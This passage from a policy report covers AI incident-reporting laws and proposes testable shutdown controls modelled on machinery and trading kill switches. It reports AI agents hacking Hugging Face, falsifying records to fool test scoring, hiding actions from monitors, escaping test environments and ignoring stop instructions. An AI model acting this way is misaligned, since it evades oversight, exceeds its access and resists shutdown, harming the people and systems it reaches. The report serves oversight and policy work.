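If the agent was collecting passwords and the developer recognised the danger on Thursday, the developer would have to report it by Sunday, 7 March in New York and Illinois, by 9 March under the Code, and by 19 March in California.

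SB 53's reporting trigger covers deception against the developer. If a bank ran the agent and the agent hid its actions only from the bank's monitor, the developer could argue that it owed no report, although the danger would be the same. This gap will probably grow as more businesses run agents with their own monitoring. A state could close it by adding "or deployer" to the trigger.

### What companies have reported so far

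No US law seems to have required OpenAI to report the July break-in. The laws in New York and Illinois were not yet in force. Mission Local reported that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report. His office later added that SB 53 was not meant to require a report of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

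Snow's reading fits the text fairly well. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face found the agents had accessed only five customer datasets, so the damage was far below SB 53's threshold of $1 billion. Somebody could still argue that the break-in showed a higher risk of catastrophe, since SB 53 names cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight. But the deception trigger also requires the model to have deceived its developer, and the agents falsified records mostly to fool the test's scoring.

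SB 53 did not cover the breaches by Anthropic's and Meta's models either, according to Mission Local. It also did not cover a May incident, which OpenAI had not disclosed, in which the company's agents took over a German website. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, believes the earlier bill would have applied to the Hugging Face incident. New York's original RAISE Act might also have covered it if the act had been in force. According to Mondaq, the act's reporting triggers included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", provided the event suggested that the model could cause critical harm. New York dropped that broader trigger when it aligned its law with California's.

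OpenAI's clearest duty to report was in Europe. It had signed the Code, which lists cyberattacks among the incidents to report, and it found evidence of its agents' involvement on 20 July. If the Code covers models in testing, the first report was due by 25 July. One of the two models was already on sale, which strengthens the case that the Code applied. OpenAI has since reported incidents to the AI Office, but the reports and their dates do not appear to be public, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI met the deadline or thought the deadline applied.

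California has not published anything about reports under SB 53. Starting on 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual summary without company names. A summary with no incidents could mean either that no model crossed the threshold or that companies were not reporting. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

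A lawsuit that California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, filed against OpenAI on 16 November gave a better idea of the number of incidents. According to the complaint, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing (KPBS, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). By then OpenAI had publicly reported 27 such incidents, according to International Business Times UK. The larger figure counts reported losses of control, not successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegations. OpenAI responded that the suit singled it out for a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

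Bonta accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and of unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The laws against public nuisance and unfair business practices, unlike SB 53, let him ask for an injunction. He is also seeking $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for every violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the two entities would owe $400,000 in total, less than half the maximum fine for a single missed report under SB 53. A court could count differently, for example by the number of people OpenAI misled.

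Two days after Bonta sued, California released recommendations for a stricter law. They include wider incident reporting, verified protocols for shutting models down, and a state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The recommendations are not yet law, but if California adopted all three, a report that a shutdown had failed could lead directly to a state shutdown order. No state's current frontier-model law allows such an order.

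### Should companies report near misses?

Aviation authorities collect reports of near misses so they can learn about hazards before they cause crashes. In October 1974 a United Airlines crew misunderstood an approach to Dulles airport near Washington and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but not other airlines. Six weeks later a TWA crew made a similar mistake and crashed, killing all 92 people on board. In 1976 the United States set up a confidential reporting system run by NASA, which has no power to punish pilots. Pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty.

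When an OpenAI team noticed in May 2026 that agents had reached the internet, Anthropic did not yet know about its own models' break-ins. A short notice about OpenAI's discovery would have given Anthropic a reason to check its logs.

Near misses are particularly useful for learning about shutdown. Deaths caused by a model that delays a stop command should be extremely rare, so a rule that requires reports only after such deaths will collect almost no evidence. Failed stops that hurt nobody are probably more common, and each one can show whether the model interfered or the control was faulty. The Code mentions near misses only as background to a serious incident that a company already has to report. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence before lawmakers choose stricter rules, and concludes that California still has to ensure companies report enough about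 serious incidents. SB 53 will not produce much of that evidence if the reporting threshold leaves out nearly everything that has happened so far.

The most obvious objection is the volume of reports. A company with 40 failed stops a day would have nearly 15,000 a year, and a small state office could miss the few that matter. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* warns that SB 53's regular summaries of internal risk assessments may become a formality, because large developers have to file them even when nothing has changed. A better rule would require monthly totals of failed stops, and an individual report only if the agent hid its actions, reached a system outside its task or kept running beyond a set time.

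Reports can also expose security weaknesses. An account of how an agent got out of a test environment would help anyone who wanted to make another agent do the same. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and officials must strongly consider security and trade secrets before sharing the reports with other agencies. These precautions are reasonable, but other developers may learn nothing until the yearly summary. Once the weakness is fixed, the state could send them a short warning without naming the company.

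The objection about incentives is harder to answer, because a company with poor monitoring will have less to report. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI asked California to require monitoring for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. This would help, but OpenAI described these incidents as conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise that party's confidential information, which would not cover an agent that hid only from its own developer.

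Employees could report some of what their company overlooks or ignores. SB 53 protects staff who disclose certain dangers, but *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) points out that it covers only employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety incidents. Contractors, outside auditors and most other staff are left out. Luskin also thinks the law sets too high a bar by focusing on severe harm. An engineer who saw an agent ignore a stop command might not know whether the law protected them. Illinois will also have confidential channels for employees' concerns, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

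Bonta's lawsuit could make companies more reluctant to look for incidents. It cites incidents that OpenAI disclosed voluntarily and the number it gave investigators, so another company's lawyers might advise it to count incidents less carefully. Aviation reporting programs address this by protecting people who report honest mistakes, but not those who break the rules deliberately. A state could promise not to fine a company for a failed stop that it reported within three days, while still punishing it for letting a run continue after a serious alert. The state would give up little, since the fines are small, and it would learn about failures it might otherwise miss.

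## Can a shutdown requirement be specified, tested and made to work?

The frontier-model laws now in force don't define a successful stop, and companies need that definition before they can report a failure. Two older sets of rules do define one in some detail. One covers emergency stops on machines, and the other requires trading firms to be able to cancel all their orders at once.

### Emergency stops on machines

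The EU's Machinery Regulation of 2023, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of laws, requires most machines to have an emergency stop. The device must halt the hazardous process "as quickly as possible, without creating additional risks". The regulation gives no figure in seconds, which makes sense, since a saw and a loaded crane can't safely stop at the same speed. Instead it lists properties that the stop must have:

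- It works at all times, whatever mode the machine is in.
- The command stays in force until somebody deliberately releases it. Releasing it permits a restart but does not cause one.
- It also stops connected equipment that would be dangerous if it kept running.
- Once somebody has given a stop command, nothing may prevent the machine from stopping.

The last requirement is closer to a rule on shutdown resistance than anything in the AI Act. Manufacturers must also prevent a machine that learns from changing its own settings or rules where the change could create a hazard. A company selling a robot in Europe like the one in Palisade's experiment would have to meet both requirements. A coding agent in a data centre is not a machine, so the regulation does not cover it.

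The rules are stricter for machines that run without an operator beside them. A remote-controlled machine must stop by itself if it receives no validation signal within a set time. OpenAI built its Control Room on a similar principle, so its inference engines refuse requests when Control Room fails. This is probably the most useful idea for AI, because a runaway system would stop when its permission ran out, without the operator having to reach it.

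According to EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency, manufacturers get the technical details mainly from European standards. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), an international standard for emergency stops, refers engineers to a further standard for the electrical parts. A regulator can therefore check whether a stop button is good enough by comparing it with a published design.

### Cancelling every order at once

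A faulty trading algorithm can lose a great deal of money before anyone understands what it is doing. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* therefore requires firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on every exchange they use. Firms must also know which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order, so that they can cancel one algorithm's orders without cancelling the rest.

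ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, explains in *Kill functionality* (2017) that a trading firm may combine switches and procedures across separate systems rather than build a single switch, as long as "a single decision" can withdraw all orders or any subset of them. The same approach would suit AI companies. OpenAI, for example, runs research and customer services on different systems, and a rule could require that a single decision can shut down both without making the company merge them.

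The trading rules contain something that AI laws lack, which is a schedule of tests:

- Each year, the firm tests the kill function and its other controls at twice the highest volume of messages and trades of the previous six months.
- Each year, it tests its plans for keeping the business going, which include shutting down an algorithm without disrupting the market.
- Each year, it simulates cyberattacks on its own systems.
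- From time to time, it checks that staff with enough authority can reach each other outside trading hours.

Alerts must appear within five seconds of the event. The trader in charge of an algorithm and a risk control function that does not answer to the trader must both watch it. A similar arrangement might have helped OpenAI on 27 June, when its on-call staff let a suspicious run continue.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires exchanges to have their own kill function. An exchange can use it when a firm is technically unable to cancel its orders, or after a regulator has suspended the firm. For AI, the equivalent would be a cloud company that can stop a developer's model if the developer's own control fails.

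Failed controls at the American broker Knight Capital show why the tests matter. On 1 August 2012, a software fault sent more than 4 million orders to the market in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Knight lost more than $460 million. According to the SEC (2013), the US markets regulator, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails identifying an error before trading opened, and nobody acted on them.

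Knight was already subject to a rule on such controls. The Federal Register's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) requires brokers to keep them under their "direct and exclusive control", with limited exceptions, and to review them at least once a year. Knight's review mostly listed the controls and checked that they worked as intended. The SEC faulted Knight for not considering what would happen if a component malfunctioned. An AI company could easily make the same mistake by testing its off switch only under normal conditions and recording that the model stopped.

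Even when a rule is mature, regulators need to inspect firms for compliance. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a page of findings from the body that oversees American brokers, still describes firms that let an exchange set their limits or can't show which systems their yearly review covered. In Europe, ESMA (2026) published a briefing for national supervisors because their practices had diverged on issues such as testing and outsourcing.

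Both precedents have limits. The trading function cancels waiting orders, but the firm keeps whatever it has already bought, just as stopping an AI agent does not recall an email it has sent. Both also depend on the operator knowing where to find everything that must be stopped. A factory press stays in the factory, and a trading firm has a list of the exchanges it has joined. OpenAI overlooked a running version of its own model in July, so a rule for AI would have to require an inventory of running models as well as a switch.

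### What AI standards offer so far

The best-known American standard on AI risk, the AI Risk Management Framework, already mentions deactivation. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, published it in 2023. Under item Manage 2.4, quoted in Mondaq's *Implementing the NIST Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, organisations should have mechanisms, and people responsible for them, to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" AI systems that behave inconsistently with their intended use.

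This covers both the capability to shut a system down and the authority to do so within the organisation. But it sets no time limit or test, so a company could meet it with a written procedure and a phone number. The framework is also voluntary, as NIST notes. According to its *Manage* page, NIST is now updating the framework and could add a measurable criterion.

NIST launched a separate effort on agents, the AI Agent Standards Initiative, on 17 February 2026. It is meant to produce voluntary guidelines, encourage open-source protocols and support security research, according to Mondaq's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative*. It opened with a request for comments on agent security and a paper on how to identify agents and control what they may do. Identity is a sensible place to start, because an operator can't revoke an agent's access without knowing which credentials belong to it, but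 identifying an agent doesn't test whether it stops.

In Europe, the standards for the AI Act's stop button are late. Providers that follow a standard the EU has formally recognised are presumed to comply with the part of the law it covers, so the standard will largely determine how effective the button has to be. If it requires only a visible on-screen control, a provider could comply with a button that sends the agent a request to stop, which the agent could ignore.

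ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023 by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, and auditors can certify companies against it. A certificate is evidence that a company has procedures, but little evidence that a particular model would shut down when told to. ISO/IEC TS 8200, from 2024, is more relevant to shutdown because it covers the controllability of automated AI systems, including how control passes from the system to a person and how to verify this. It is a general framework, so a regulator would still have to choose the limits that a frontier model must meet.

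The Stop Rogue AI Act would give NIST a firmer instruction. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced it in September 2026. *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (Office of Josh Gottheimer, 2026) describes standards for finding every agent on an organisation's systems, verifying who built it, monitoring it in real time, and revoking its access "at any time". NIST would have a year to write the standards, which would also cover tamper-proof logs, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026).

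Federal agencies and their contractors would have to build these safeguards into how they buy and use agents, while other organisations would get guidance. The requirement could still have a wide effect, since a vendor that sells to the government may not want to maintain a weaker product for everyone else. Some of the bill's supporters have a commercial interest in it. Palo Alto Networks sells network security. Infoblox sells tools based on the internet's domain name system, and it praised the bill for favouring standards built on that system.

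Lawler presents the bill as an alternative to slowing AI down, arguing in IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* that a moratorium would not create a kill switch or an inventory of the agents already on a hospital's network. He is right about the inventory, but the bill would help an organisation cut off an agent without stopping the model behind it. Hugging Face had not deployed the agents that attacked it in July, so its inventory would not have included them, although better monitoring might have caught them earlier.

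The bill does address a real weakness among businesses that use agents. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* reports that 79% of 459 security and compliance professionals surveyed by the software company Kiteworks said their organisation had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. Kiteworks sells security products and had predicted 60%, so the exact figure warrants some caution, but even half that share would be a problem.

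Neither the NIST framework nor Article 14 of the AI Act sets a number that an inspector could check. The Stop Rogue AI Act would leave the choice of number to NIST.

### What a test would measure

A regulator would do better to test the shutdown control than the model. A model's test results depend heavily on the prompt. A control that does not need the model's cooperation should work whatever the model tends to do, so its test results should be easier to repeat. Four measurements would cover most of what matters.

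| Measurement | What the tester records |
|---|---|
| Time to stop | The time from the decision to the last output, for the slowest job |
| Share of copies reached | The copies that stopped, as a share of all the copies the tester can find |
| Dependence on the model | Whether the stop still works if a simple program that ignores every stop request takes the model's place |
| Safe state afterwards | Whether anything restarts, which actions remain unfinished, and whether essential services have moved to a backup |

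Companies should report the time it takes to stop a system separately from the time it takes to notice a problem and decide to stop it. In OpenAI's September incident, the alert reportedly came quickly but the stop did not, so alert times alone would have made the response look very good.

An average would also hide the failures that matter. If a stop reaches 99% of 1,200 agents, 12 are still running, and they could be the ones that caused the alarm. The tester can't rely on the company's list to count them, because a forgotten copy would be missing from it. Records of chip use, power consumption and cloud bills could show that something unlisted is running.

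Replacing the model with an uncooperative program makes the third measurement fairly cheap to run. The test distinguishes a real off switch from an instruction in the prompt, and Grok 4 ignored such an instruction in most of Palisade's runs. The test does not rule out that a capable model could interfere with the control, so the company would still need a security review of who and what can change it.

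Safe state is the hardest to score because it depends on the task. For a coding agent, it might be enough that the files are intact and the credentials no longer work. An agent that pays invoices should leave a list of payments that the bank has received but not completed. The developer could define the safe state for each use in advance, and the tester could check whether the system reaches it.

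By the method Lynch and colleagues use for their intervals, a company would need about 380 drills without a failure to show that its switch fails less than 1% of the time, and even then only if the drills resemble real emergencies. For individual research jobs, that is about one drill a day for a year, which a large laboratory could automate. A company would not want to shut down a public service 380 times, but it could stop one region or a small share of traffic at a time, and rehearse the full shutdown on a separate copy of the system, as the trading rules require for stress tests.

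Some drills should include a fault. The tester might cut off one data centre or tell the engineer on duty not to answer the phone. Knight's controls looked adequate until a component behaved in a way the firm's review had not covered.

A short rule based on these measurements could require a company to be able, with a single decision, to stop every copy of a model that it controls within five minutes, without the model's cooperation, and to keep them stopped until a named person permits a restart. Five minutes is an example, but Control Room suggests it is achievable for research. The Department of Homeland Security could write a rule like this if Congress passed the AI Kill Switch Act.

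### Technical objections

Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point argues that AI is on phones, laptops and networks as well as in data centres, and that "you'd have to find all of it" before shutting it down, ITPro reports. She is right about small models, and about downloaded or stolen copies of larger ones, which a developer's switch can't reach. The results of a shutdown test should therefore include the number of copies outside the company's control, even if they don't count as failures. The switch is still worth having for models that only their developers run, including those behind the main incidents of 2026.

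Large developers also spread their work over many regions, and a stop command may not reach all of them. Permissions that expire solve most of this problem, because a region that loses contact stops by itself, but they also make the system less reliable. If permissions last 30 seconds, a one-minute outage of the control system will halt every healthy job too. Ten-minute permissions would let those jobs survive the outage, but a dangerous agent that has lost contact could also run for up to ten more minutes. A developer could reasonably choose short permissions for cyber evaluations and longer ones for a hospital's assistant.

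Backup systems can undo a shutdown. Cloud software commonly restarts a program that has crashed or moves its work to another machine, and it may treat a deliberate stop as a crash. Machinery rules prevent this by requiring the stop command to stay in force until somebody releases it. Similarly, the trading rules keep an algorithm that has repeated itself too many times disabled until a designated member of staff turns it back on. For AI, permission should be withdrawn at a point the restarted program has to pass, such as the inference service, so that a new copy is blocked too. A tester can check this by waiting after the stop and then deliberately triggering the backup.

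A stronger objection is that a shutdown could harm hospitals or power companies. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns that work built around a model could be disrupted overnight. Smaller organisations are probably more exposed, because they tend to depend on the same few models and have less money for alternatives. Milder steps than a full shutdown help only if the developer can tell its customers apart, and in June Anthropic could not distinguish its customers by nationality.

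Customers also need a fallback, and Barlet advises them not to depend on one provider. The fallback has to be different enough to stay available in the same emergency. An older version of the same model might share the fault that led to the shutdown, and a second product might run on the same model under another name. Essential services should know which model they depend on and practise working without it, just as hospitals test their generators. Exempting these services from shutdown orders would be worse, because an out-of-control agent is especially dangerous inside a hospital's systems.

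An attacker who took over the switch could cause the same disruption on purpose. Engineers have dealt with milder versions of this problem for years. A European Commission document on emergency stops describes devices protected against accidental use, and the Machinery Regulation requires control systems to withstand foreseeable malicious attempts. Trading firms must restrict and monitor the people with critical access to their systems.

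Too much protection would make the switch slow, however. If three executives have to approve a stop, it may come after the damage is done. One compromise would follow the machinery rules, under which using one of a machine's control positions locks out the others, except for their stop controls. An AI company could let any of several trained people stop a job but require two to restart it. Withdrawing a whole public service might also need two, since a false alarm would do so much more harm. If the switch can only stop the model, an attacker who seizes it can cause an outage but does not gain control of the model or its weights.

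Some security specialists think the debate starts too late. SC Media's opinion piece *A ‘kill switch’ law only makes sense for a worst-case scenario* argues that the model has already acted by the time anyone reaches for the switch, and that the real failure in each major incident was an agent with more access than anyone intended. It recommends instead checking every request an agent makes and revoking access automatically when the agent's behaviour drifts. These controls would prevent more harm than a switch could. The Machinery Regulation similarly treats the emergency stop as a backup to other safeguards, not a substitute for them. But a company with good access controls would rarely need its switch, so without regular drills it might not find out that the switch had stopped working until it was needed.
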